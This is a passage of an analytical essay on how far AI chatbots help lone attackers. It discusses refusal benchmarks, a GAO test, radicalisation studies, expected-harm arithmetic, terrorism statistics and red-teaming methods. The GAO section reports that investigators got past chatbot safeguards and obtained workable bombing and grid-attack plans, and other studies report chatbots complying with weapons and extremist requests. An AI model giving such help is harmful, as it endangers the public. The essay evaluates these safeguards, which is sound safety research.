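Refusal rates are more informative when compared across topics within one test. The models refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They also complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning by AI agents. Hadley concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected.

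How much this unevenness matters depends on what stops attackers:

- **Edged weapons.** A low refusal rate probably costs little, since nearly everyone already owns a kitchen knife and knows how to use it.
- **Firearms.** Here it could cost more. Guns caused most of the deaths in the European data on lone actors, and many of the guns were illegal, so access was a real obstacle for some attackers.
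- **Improvised chemical weapons.** This is the most surprising result, because chemical weapons are among the dangers that developers' frameworks cover. But many of the models came from companies other than the few with detailed frameworks, and the average doesn't show which ones answered.

The benchmark also reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information, and that nine gave accurate instructions someone could act on. Because the benchmark groups explosives with CBRN weapons, its results don't show how many of these models helped with anything on the scale that developers worry about most.

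### Four plans for government investigators

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether persistent users could get a complete attack plan from a chatbot. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November. In spring 2026, investigators used Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without revealing who they were. They asked two of the chatbots, chosen at random, for help planning a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid.

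All four produced a plan with a method and specific targets in less than 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and judged that all four plans contained enough information to plan and carry out an attack.

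The plans also had mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one had roads in the wrong place and another overlooked walls that would have blocked the view of the targets. An attacker could have found these mistakes by visiting the site, as GAO did. A mistake in a bomb's construction is harder for a beginner to notice, and GAO checked only what it safely could.

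GAO ran the test once on each chatbot, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four attempts succeeded, which shows that safeguards on these widely used products can fail. Four attempts are too few to establish how often they fail, since the same result is compatible with a true success rate of only about half. The results also can't be used to compare the chatbots' safety, because GAO anonymized them in the results and randomly assigned them different tasks.

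The investigators may have been better at this than most attackers, and GAO acknowledges that the time could vary with the user's experience. They also had no reason to fear the police, whereas a real attacker who spends hours asking about bombs and being refused leaves the company a record of his intentions. GAO tested what information the investigators could get, but not whether the companies would have recognised a dangerous person and reported him.

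GAO says that the information wasn't new but that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of "weeks or months". Saving that much time could matter to someone whose resolve might fade. But GAO describes no second team that planned the same attack with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an estimate, and the test doesn't show whether a plan made without chatbots would have been worse or only slower.

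Two of the four plans in the test were for bombings, which lone attackers often attempt and seldom carry out well. The other two were for attacks on equipment. None was for a shooting, stabbing or vehicle attack on a crowd, so the test provides little evidence about the methods that lone attackers use most successfully. Like the developers' approach, the test started with an ambitious attack and measured whether AI could help.

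The companies largely answered that they keep improving their products. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. These replies are reasonable, but outsiders can't check them because GAO withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, plans hearings on AI risks after the new Congress meets in January.

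### Longer conversations

Most of Hadley's figures come from the easiest kind of test, with one question and no follow-up, so he calls every figure a lower bound. They probably are a lower bound on how much harmful material a persistent user could get, but they aren't one on how much harm would follow, because people may fail to use what they are told.

The best evidence on longer conversations concerns extremist beliefs. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), supported by Britain's AI Security Institute, analysed about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots, including companions designed to act like friends. The study scored each response from one to five for its risk of feeding antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants.

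Mainstream chatbots' average score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. About one response in 30 was high-risk, and companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones. Scores changed little as the scenarios moved closer to harmful action, although a careful chatbot should have pushed back harder. Once a chatbot adopted a way of responding, it tended to stick to it.

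The half-point rise is modest and leaves the average near the low end of the scale. The high-risk answers endorsed conspiracy theories more often than they urged violence. The study therefore doesn't show that long conversations produce better attack plans, but it found that a chatbot's first answer doesn't reliably predict its tenth, which is a problem for any benchmark that stops after one answer.

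Dukić and colleagues also found that risk depended more on the chatbot than on what the user wrote. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave 162 high-risk responses out of 180, while Claude was the only chatbot that consistently calmed conversations down. Differences this large are hard to attribute to the testers' choice of questions.

The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are also working on this problem. They are developing a benchmark that uses AI to simulate conversations in which a user may be moving towards violence, as Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* explains.

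### How the tests compare with the biology trials

Researchers have studied AI help with biological weapons much more rigorously than AI help with ordinary violence.

| Study | Size | Comparison without AI | What people did with the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Killer Apps* | 720 responses from ten chatbots | None reported | Nothing |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Almost 2,500 responses from 27 models | Automated web searches | Nothing |
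| GAO | Four plans, one per chatbot | None described | Investigators checked parts of the plans |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 participants, all CBRN domains | People with a search engine | Wrote plans for specialists to score blind |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 participants | People with the internet | Eight weeks of laboratory work |

Only the last two studies measure uplift in people. A model's explanations can be good without improving people's plans, as happened with chemistry in the Amazon trial. A grader reading only the model's answers would have missed this. The answers that Tech Against Terrorism counted as usable might also fail to improve people's plans.

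Money explains part of the difference. The Active Site laboratory trial was expensive, while Tech Against Terrorism paid for its own pilot. But a planning trial like Amazon's wouldn't need a laboratory. Researchers could give one group a chatbot and another a search engine, ask both to plan a conventional attack, and have police specialists score the plans without knowing which tool each group had used.

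Such a trial would probably find little uplift for the simplest attacks, because people without a chatbot could already write a workable plan. That result would support the developers' reason for leaving those attacks out of their thresholds. The trial might find more uplift for attacks that require coordination or long concealment. It couldn't measure encouragement, because a volunteer playing an attacker has no real intention for the chatbot to strengthen.

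### What developers already test

Developers can reply that they already test how their models handle violent requests under their ordinary usage policies. They publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. A system card typically gives, for each subject, the share of a fixed set of forbidden requests that the model handled acceptably.

A developer can run these tests before release and repeat them on every version, which an outside group working with a public product can't do. But the developer also writes the questions and decides what counts as acceptable. A score of 99 percent on one company's questions doesn't contradict a much lower score on Tech Against Terrorism's, because the two sets may cover different subjects and differ in difficulty. The 99 percent score also doesn't show how serious the remaining 1 percent of answers were.

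All four chatbots in GAO's tests came from large companies with safety teams, and the safeguards on all four eventually failed. These results are harder to reconcile with the claim that ordinary testing is enough than with the more modest claim that testing and training stop casual requests but not determined people. If the modest claim is right, the amount of protection depends on how many would-be attackers make only casual requests.

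All three tests took place before OpenAI's October rules on past massacres and warning signs. Single questions couldn't show whether those rules work, because ChatGPT is now supposed to consider what a user has said in other recent chats. A tester would instead have to build a history of worrying conversations, ask an ordinary question, and compare the answer with one given to a user without that history.

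## Frequent small attacks and rare catastrophes

A lone attacker is far more likely to pick up a knife than to make a virus, and AI developers can accept this without changing their threat models. They aren't trying to forecast the commonest attack. They want to know where a model could add the most harm, much as a household insures against fire although it will lose more umbrellas than houses. The reasoning comes down to a multiplication:

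added harm = number of attempts × change in the chance of success × deaths per success

If the deaths per success are high enough, an attack that hardly anyone attempts can come out ahead of one that happens every week.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller formula. It multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm in a world with AI, then subtracts the same product for a world without it. This matters because AI can change all three numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three effects: a higher chance of success ("efficacy uplift"), more attacks ("volume uplift") and the ability to go after bigger or better-defended victims ("target uplift"). The short formula covers only the first.

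### An example with invented numbers

Either kind of attack can dominate, depending on numbers that are very hard to know. Every figure in this table is made up.

| Hypothetical case | Attempts a year | Rise in chance of success | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attacks | 1,000 | 2 in 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Catastrophic attacks, tiny AI effect | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
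| Catastrophic attacks, small AI effect | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 |

The last two rows differ only in whether AI improves the attacker's chances by one in a million or by one in ten thousand, a difference too small for any uplift trial to detect. Yet simple attacks add eight times as many deaths as catastrophic ones if the improvement is one in a million, and less than a tenth as many if it is one in ten thousand.

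The figure of 40 added deaths a year from simple attacks may also be too low, because it assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. Suppose that 25 percent of attempts succeeded before AI and 27 percent do now, but that chatbots also encourage more people to try, raising the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,100 a year. Deaths then rise from 500 to 594 a year, so AI has added 94 instead of 40. A developer that measures only technical help would miss more than half of the increase.

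The 500 deaths in the last row are a long-run average. The added chance of a catastrophe is one in 2,000 a year, so in nearly every year nobody would die and the developer's precautions would look like a waste of money.

### An attempt with real estimates

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this calculation for individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He estimated how many people could make a suitable virus and avoid being stopped, what share of them would try each year, how often an attempt would cause an epidemic, and how many people would then die. He compared the present with a future in which AI lets an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make such a virus and helps them plan. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work and gave their own estimates.

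| Estimate (90 percent range) | Without such AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

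These figures, which assume that nobody adds further safeguards, favour the developers' position by a wide margin. Even the low end of Righetti's range with AI is 1,200 expected deaths a year worldwide, while lone actors in the European database killed 195 people in thirty countries over fifteen years. A critic who accepts the method of calculation has to dispute its inputs.

The weakest input is the share of capable people who would try. Righetti estimates it at about 0.3 in a million each year for people with laboratory doctorates in biology and 0.03 in a million for science graduates. He also assumes that AI would double the graduates' rate, presumably because more people attempt what looks possible. No dataset could confirm rates that low. Anterola and colleagues set up a similar calculation for biological weapons but declined to give a number because they found the evidence too thin.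 That seems the better choice for a legal threshold, which a company either meets or doesn't. But even a very wide range is more useful than no estimate for deciding whether to spend money on precautions.

Many small attacks can also add up to a large amount of damage. Anterola and colleagues put the worldwide damage from cybercrime at roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised that by a fifth, it would add $100 billion a year, even if no single crime counted as a catastrophe. California's law on frontier AI counts property damage from a single incident, so it could fail to cover any of that increase.

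### How unevenly terrorism kills

The record of past attacks partly supports developers, because a few attacks account for a large share of the deaths. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2006. The average attack killed about four people, while the September 11 attack on New York killed 2,749, more than 600 times as many. Statisticians call a distribution with such extreme values heavy-tailed.

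Clauset and colleagues found that the frequency of attacks that killed at least 12 people followed a power law. The probability of an attack with x deaths was proportional to x<sup>−α</sup>, with α = 2.38 ± 0.06, so each doubling of the death toll makes an attack about five times rarer, whether from 20 deaths to 40 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

Rounding the exponent to 2.4 makes it easy to work out how much the largest attacks matter. For attacks at least k times the minimum size:

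- share of attacks = k<sup>−(α−1)</sup>, which for k = 100 is 100<sup>−1.4</sup>, or about 0.16 percent
- share of deaths = k<sup>−(α−2)</sup>, which for k = 100 is 100<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 16 percent

So the formula predicts that roughly one in 600 attacks in the tail causes about a sixth of the tail's deaths. The tail held 547 of the 9,101 attacks, so about one of them should have reached 1,200 deaths, a hundred times the minimum. One did, in New York, and it caused about 7 percent of the deaths in the whole dataset. The predicted share of deaths is sensitive to the exponent, and would be 25 percent at 2.3 and 10 percent at 2.5.

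Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports a power law in attacks between 2002 and 2014, even within single cities. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) got an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1 from 13,274 deadly attacks. But two other curves, on which huge attacks are somewhat rarer, fitted the data about as well. Depending on the curve, they estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance that at least one attack as deadly as September 11 would occur between 1968 and 2007.

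Their results also support the critics. Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack that size within ten years if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 4 to 12 percent chance if there were 400. If small and large attacks come from the same process, a chatbot that encourages small attacks also makes a very deadly one more likely. When they separated attacks by weapon, explosives contributed most to the risk of a huge attack, followed by fire and firearms. Chemical and biological attacks could be very large, but were so rare at every size that they contributed less. Developers' thresholds therefore leave out the weapons that have contributed most to the risk of a huge attack so far.

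This pattern may not hold for people acting alone, because the data include every kind of attacker. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes two explanations for the power law. In one, terrorists plan attacks of all sizes and governments stop most of the big ones. In the other, terrorist cells merge and break up, and bigger cells carry out deadlier attacks. If the second explanation is right, someone who always works alone would rarely carry out the deadliest attacks, unless technology gave him the abilities of a larger cell. Lone attacks do vary widely in deadliness, though. Breivik killed 77 of the 195 people killed in the European data.

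### Why the curve can't be stretched to pandemics

Righetti estimates that, without advanced AI, there would be one epidemic in about 670 years, and he expects it to kill about 2.5 million people. Extending the terrorism curve to a million deaths gives a much lower frequency, roughly once in half a million years, using the 2007 exponent and the number of large attacks in that dataset.

The two answers differ so much because they describe different processes. Bombs and bullets kill people nearby and then the attack is over, but an infectious disease keeps spreading, so its death toll depends on the virus, hospitals and how governments respond. Data on bombings and shootings is therefore a poor basis for forecasting deaths from a disease. The extrapolation also extends to a death toll more than 350 times that of the deadliest attack in the data, where curves that fit the known attacks equally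 well give very different answers.

Restricting the data to chemical and biological attacks doesn't give a reliable estimate. Clauset and colleagues had only 19 such attacks and, counting both deaths and injuries, got an exponent of 1.5. Any exponent below 2 implies an infinite average number of casualties, which would make catastrophes seem like the only attacks worth preparing for. But the largest of the 19 was the Tokyo subway attack, recorded in the data as causing about 5,000 casualties, and the team acknowledges that this figure is too high. According to Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, about 4,400 of the people who went to hospital were worried but showed no symptoms of poisoning.

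Natural epidemics are a limited guide to the risk of catastrophic attacks. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) re-examined a claim that epidemic death tolls follow a power law and found the evidence inconclusive. Other distributions, in which the most extreme tolls are rarer, could fit the data equally well. Records of natural outbreaks also don't show how often someone would start one deliberately.

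All these methods assume that the future resembles the past. Clauset and Woodard call this a strong assumption and doubt that it holds over long periods, since technology and politics change. Developers and their critics disagree about whether AI has changed the danger, and data from before 2008 can't settle that question.

### How little a clean record rules out

Critics can point out that no lone attacker has ever caused a pandemic. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people have tried. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n straight failures are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 3/n.

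None of the 89 biological plots counted in the Amazon-led study caused 100 or more casualties. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3.4 percent. For the 23 plots in which anyone used a weapon, the limit is about one in eight, so the lack of a mass-casualty attack among them is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. It also treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, whereas many of these plotters used crude toxins that could never have killed a crowd. But a record with no successes can't show that a danger is negligible when one success might kill a million people.

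Another 25 years without a lone attacker causing an epidemic would barely help anyone choose between Righetti's two scenarios. If the true chance of such an epidemic were 0.15 percent a year, 25 years without one would be 96 percent likely. At 1 percent a year, nearly seven times the risk, it would still be 78 percent likely.

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who, relying only on the historical record, would have expected no American presidents to be killed in office over the next forty years, when in fact assassins killed three. The commentary also notes that terrorist attacks tend to cluster because one makes others more likely. Ackerman and Jacome expect attacks with weapons of mass destruction to cluster too, since a first success, even a lucky one, would show others that it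 can be done.

### The anthrax letters

The best-known case of a capable lone attacker is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States. Letters containing anthrax spores, posted that autumn to news organisations and two senators, killed five people and made 17 seriously ill. The death toll understates the damage, because the attack also disrupted the post and closed a Senate office building. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a civilian scientist who worked for the US Army, but he died in 2008 before any trial.

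If the FBI was right, one person can produce a sophisticated biological agent without an organisation's support. Investigators took about five years to suspect him, which suggests that a skilled insider is hard to catch. Ackerman and Jacome say he came close to being a "superempowered individual", a single fanatic able to upend a whole society, but they don't think anyone has clearly become one yet.

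However, the case is weak evidence about chatbots. Ivins had the training and worked where the material was, so a chatbot would have helped him little or not at all. AI could give more people similar knowledge, but not the access that came with his job. The agent was sophisticated, but Ackerman and Jacome judge that the way he spread it was not, which kept the harm well below a catastrophe. It also isn't clear that he wanted to cause mass death.

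Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Hardly anyone with the skill wants to use it this way. Critics can take this as a sign that lack of motive is the main limit on attacks and that spreading the skill more widely would change little.

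But even if a motive is very rare, more people will have it in a larger population. If one capable person in ten million tries each year, a rise from 89,000 capable people to 981,000 raises the expected number of attempts from about one a century to about ten. The people who become capable through AI may also differ from today's biologists, who spent years in a profession that trains and monitors them. Transformer asks whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no special expertise, would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he could. We can't tell from the records, because such people have never had the choice. Most lone attackers seem to use what they already have, which suggests that few would switch, but a few could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

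### What the attention costs

Terrorism researchers who consider the danger overstated accept that officials must think about unlikely disasters. They object to the time and money this takes from other work, and think more of both should go to countering hostile states and organised criminals using AI for cyberattacks.

They also worry that alarm reinforces itself. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade, in which people find a danger more plausible because they keep hearing about it, and then repeat it to others. The researchers' main example is the fear that weapons of mass destruction would reach groups like al-Qaeda, which was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. That false alarm did enormous harm, but Iraq is a poor parallel for a laboratory test, because a developer that overestimates a biological risk mostly wastes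 money and frustrates some biologists. The comparison fits better if fear of AI leads governments to adopt drastic policies.

Experts have overestimated these weapons before. Righetti reports that in a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent. That forecast may have been correct, since militants in Iraq used chemical weapons during that time. But as of 2018, Ackerman and Jacome knew of no unequivocal mass-destruction attack by a terrorist or other non-state group, and they thought some of the fear was overblown. A forecast that covers both a small chlorine attack and the destruction of a city isn't much help in deciding how much to spend.

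Analysts have also taken some threats too lightly. Broekaert and Clarke quote the terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits that he and many colleagues dismissed early warnings about drones. They had imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military drones, but Islamic State adapted small ones. His mistake is a reason to take warnings seriously, but it also supports the critics, because the danger came from cheap drones that experts had overlooked. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens the more likely ones. Their conclusion is close to the developers' view, although the two specialists otherwise warn against exaggeration.

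Whether focusing on catastrophes takes attention away from ordinary violence depends on the organization. A police force that moves ten detectives to a new unit has ten fewer elsewhere. The trade-off is weaker at an AI company. The virologists who design a biology test couldn't easily switch to spotting teenagers who are planning a shooting, and a system that screens conversations can look for both kinds of threat. Tests of conventional violence also cost little compared with laboratory trials. In October, OpenAI tightened its rules on past massacres while it was still dealing with a model that had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, so it could evidently work on both.

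Managers' time and the power to delay a release are harder to share, and the frameworks reserve that power for the catastrophic categories. No public study has measured whether work on one risk has reduced work on the other inside an AI company. Without evidence that it has, opportunity cost is a stronger argument against expanding catastrophe research than against also testing for everyday violence.

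### How experts rank the risks

Surveys can show whether developers' priorities are unusual. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own (the Delphi method). They rated 24 risks, from discrimination to runaway AI, but estimated probabilities only for the ones they knew about.

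One of the 24 risks was the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm. The experts gave it a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 12 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When each expert picked three main worries from the list, this was the most common choice, but only 26.8 percent included it because opinions were so divided.

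The 21 percent figure is a poor guide to the danger from lone attackers. It covers a category that ranges from national weapons programmes to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and cybercrime may already cost several times that amount each year. An expert who expected AI to make online fraud much worse could have given a high number without thinking of terrorism.

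The percentages themselves are also doubtful. The panelists were AI risk specialists, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, even with precautions, so its members seem to have been generally reluctant to give small numbers. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, although the panel answered before the much stronger models of 2026 appeared.

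Righetti's estimates are for a much narrower danger, and come to about 0.75 percent over five years without the advanced AI he describes and about 5 percent with it. Someone could accept both his figures and the panel's 21 percent and conclude that most of the risk in this category comes from states, criminal gangs and other organised groups.

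## How evaluators can sample attackers' creativity

Any calculation of expected harm starts from a list of possible attacks, and an attack left off the list adds nothing to the total. Evaluators mostly write the list themselves, so a model's test results show how it answers the questions they thought an attacker would ask.

Evaluators differ from attackers in ways that affect which attacks they think of. They tend to have advanced training, so they think of attacks that need it, and they have no wish to hurt anyone. They also have colleagues and a budget, while a lone attacker has to plan around what he lacks. Research on terrorist attacks suggests that such shortages can push people towards novel tactics.

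Most exercises also skip the step of defining the problem, because the evaluator gives the volunteer a target and a goal. Perchtold-Stefan et al. point out that creative work begins with this step. A man whose neighbour owes him money might see a debt to recover or an insult to avenge, and he will have different ideas in each case.

Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, sees a wide gap between AI safety researchers and specialists in threats such as terrorism. As a result, he writes in *Guardrails Under Test*, the literature covers what is technically possible much better than what terrorists are likely to adopt. Evaluators and governments have tried several ways of getting ideas from people unlike themselves.

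| Approach | Whose ideas it collects | What it yields | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Attackers and plotters who came to light | Methods that people chose for themselves | Lags behind new tools and misses people nobody caught |
| Company logs | Users whom a company flagged | Requests in the users' own words | Misses what the company wasn't looking for |
| Expert panels | Specialists | Detailed, workable ideas | Assumes too much skill |
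| Government exercises | Writers, engineers, hobbyists | A wide range of ideas, sometimes prototypes | Favours good stories or fundable projects |
| Crowd red-teaming | Paid or volunteer testers | Many attempts on a real model | Repeats whatever works |
| Automated red-teaming | An AI model | Very many variations | Stays close to its starting examples |

### Past cases and company logs

Tech Against Terrorism built its July 2026 benchmark from ways terrorists really use AI. It listed 151 uses (152 according to *Guardrails Under Test*) and sorted them into four domains and 13 smaller groups. The first run covered 26 of the uses, or about 17 percent.

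The run covered even those 26 thinly. Each model gave only about 90 responses, and the team used three versions of each request, which differed in the user's stated intention. If every model got the same requests, there were only about 30 different ones, or little more than one for each misuse, which is too few to show much about how a model handles a whole category.

The 17 percent doesn't measure how much real misuse the benchmark covers. If a few entries on the list account for most of what terrorists do with AI, 26 well-chosen entries might be nearly enough. But even a test of all 151 would leave out any misuse that nobody has listed.

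Past cases have an advantage over brainstorming because the ideas come from people who meant to use them. These include crude and obvious ideas that a panel of specialists might be embarrassed to suggest. But Hadley notes that prosecutions reflect what someone did months or years earlier, and by the time a case is prosecuted, people may be using much better models for other purposes.

Company logs are more current, and they show users' own problems in their own words, which no exercise can reproduce. Anthropic's study of banned accounts is an example of what a company can learn this way. But a company looks for the kinds of misuse it expects, so an unexpected kind could be missing from both its tests and its records of misuse. The company also can't reliably tell from logs whether a user is planning an attack or writing a crime novel.

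### Novelists and film-makers

The attacks of September 11 persuaded many American officials that they needed stranger ideas than their analysts produced. The official commission on the attacks blamed a "failure of imagination". According to The New Republic's *Novel Approach*, the Department of Homeland Security and consulting firms then invited officials, academics, thriller writers and self-proclaimed futurists to imagine themselves as America's adversaries.

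Within weeks of the attacks, writers and producers volunteered for brainstorming sessions at the Institute for Creative Technologies, an Army-funded centre at the University of Southern California, where they tried to guess the terrorists' next move, as The Nation's *Lights! Cameras! Attack! Hollywood Enlists* describes. In ABC News' *Government Consults Brains Behind Die Hard, MacGyver*, an institute official said it used entertainers because "they think more creatively".

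The department later set up a regular programme, the Analytic Red Cell. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog summary of a 2004 Washington Post story, reports that about 20 people met for a day in leased offices near Washington and split into small groups, each with a different question about how a terrorist might act. Participants included philosophers, programmers and a pop musician. The thriller writer Brad Thor called it the most forward-thinking programme he had ever seen, according to Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (2016), but a participant's praise is weak evidence that the ideas were useful.

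Thriller writers earn their living from surprising, high-stakes plots, but most real attackers copy something simple. Novelists will therefore suggest too many spectacular attacks. That may be fine for officials who have just failed to foresee one, but it is a poor way to learn what a lone attacker would ask a chatbot. The Nation also reports that the film-makers were happy to have senior officers hear their story lines and didn't mind hearing one another's pitches. Pitching to each other gave them a reason to be entertaining.

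Selecting participants by their credentials can also skew the sample. The science-fiction writer Arlan Andrews recruited nine fellow authors to SIGMA, a group that advises Homeland Security and other agencies. At first he took only people with doctorates, so that official Washington would take them seriously, according to ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008). The group later dropped the rule and grew to 35 members. The rule may well have helped the group get a hearing, but it made its first members even less like the people they were trying to anticipate.

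Nobody outside government can judge how well the exercises of 2001 worked. TheWrap's *Inside the Pentagon’s Secret Post-9/11 Summit With Hollywood A-Listers* reports that much of what happened at one meeting between directors and Army officers was still secret twenty years later. Even a striking match between a scenario and a later attack would prove little without a record of all the scenarios, because a group that offers 200 will get a few right by luck.

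### Engineers and hobbyists

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a more demanding exercise. Its *Mining Everyday Technologies to Anticipate Possibilities* (2016) announced Improv, a programme that invited people to show how someone could turn ordinary commercial products into a security threat. Credentialed professionals and skilled hobbyists could apply. DARPA had previously gathered small groups of technical experts for such work, but changed its approach because any group of experts "only covers a small slice of the available possibilities".

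DARPA planned to fund selected proposals through a short feasibility study. The best would be developed into working prototypes within about 90 days of the original idea, and DARPA would then test some of the prototypes in detail. A follow-on programme, *Improv 2*, which has since finished, covered small systems made from commercial parts, open-source software and easily made components.

Unlike brainstorming, prototypes show which ideas work. A novelist can ignore practical problems, such as glue that doesn't set. But each stage of the selection made the sample less like lone attackers. Applicants had technical skill and a reason to propose things that a military research agency would pay for, and the winners got money and support. Simple ideas were less likely to win, even if attackers would have preferred them.

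Improv also sampled what skilled people could build, not what they would choose to build if they wanted to hurt someone. That suited DARPA, which was worried about strategic surprise from any adversary. An AI developer could use the same design to find the limits of what a model makes possible, but would learn much less about what an attacker would pursue within those limits.

### Crowds and machines

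AI companies can get far more ideas from crowd red-teaming, in which they invite or pay large numbers of people to try to draw harmful answers from a model. The participants are more varied than a panel of specialists, and they attack a real model instead of imagining one. But paying for success distorts the sample because it encourages testers to repeat whatever works with small changes, so a thousand successful attempts may contain only a few distinct ideas.

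In automated red-teaming, one AI model writes test questions for another. The first model can produce more variations in an afternoon than a person could write in a year, which helps evaluators check whether a safeguard depends on particular wording. Its range of ideas is harder to judge. Evaluators usually give it instructions or examples to start from, and it learned from things people had already written. If the same company trained both models, they may also share blind spots.

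A large number of attempts is therefore weak evidence of broad coverage. Coverage depends on how many different kinds of ideas the attempts contain and whether attackers have the same kinds.

### The revenge test

Psychologists have tried to measure malevolent creativity directly by scoring volunteers' ideas, though their tests are far removed from terrorism. *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?* (Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version in which participants read about four everyday injustices, such as a neighbour who promises to pay for help with renovations and then denies having promised, or a roommate who throws a party during exams. Participants had three minutes per story to write down as many original ways of getting back at the offender as they could. The researchers told them that the task was hypothetical and that they could suggest things they would never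 do.

Four raters then scored what the 105 participants, most of them students, had written:

- **Fluency** is the number of different ideas that are at least slightly harmful.
- **Originality** is a rating of each idea from 1 to 4.
- **Malevolence**, or degree of harm, is another rating from 1 to 4.
- **The total score** is the number of harmful ideas with an average originality rating of at least 2.

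Participants had about 16 harmful ideas each across the four stories, and about five of those were original enough to count. If someone writes six ideas about the neighbour, four of them harmful, and raters find three of those four at least moderately original, his total for that story is three.

The total is a count, so people who write more tend to score higher. It correlated at 0.65 with fluency and at 0.36 with the number of ideas people produced on an ordinary creativity test. Antagonistic people and people who arrived in an angrier mood also scored higher. All these factors together left most of the variation between people unexplained.

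#### Who takes the tests

*Antecedents of malevolent creativity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 55 studies with 21,619 participants, and about half of the samples came from China. Bad surroundings, such as threats, exclusion or unfair treatment, were associated with more malevolent creativity (an average correlation of 0.26). But the expected range for a new study was −0.03 to 0.54, from no link to a strong one. If the average is roughly right, evaluators who brainstorm in a calm meeting room lack something that helps real attackers think of ways to do harm.

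Personal revenge is also only one motive. *Malevolent Creativity as Parochial Altruism?* argues that people may think up new ways to hurt outsiders on behalf of their own group, even at personal risk. This motive is closer to how an ideological attacker sees himself, and a story about an unpaid debt doesn't evoke it.

#### What the scores predict

People who score higher on these tests also tend to report more malicious behaviour in daily life, but the link is weak. Perchtold-Stefan et al. give correlations from 0.14 to 0.36 across several studies, which means that one measure accounts for only 2 to 13 percent of the variation in the other. Their own comparison of test scores with self-reported misconduct, such as crime and drug abuse, gave correlations of about 0.1, which could easily be due to chance.

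The link may be weak partly because the questionnaire mixes having ideas with acting on them, and most of its questions are about malice rather than originality. Zhu and colleagues note that it measures a lasting tendency, while the revenge test measures what someone comes up with when provoked. Because the two are imperfect measures of different things, they won't agree closely even if both are of some use.

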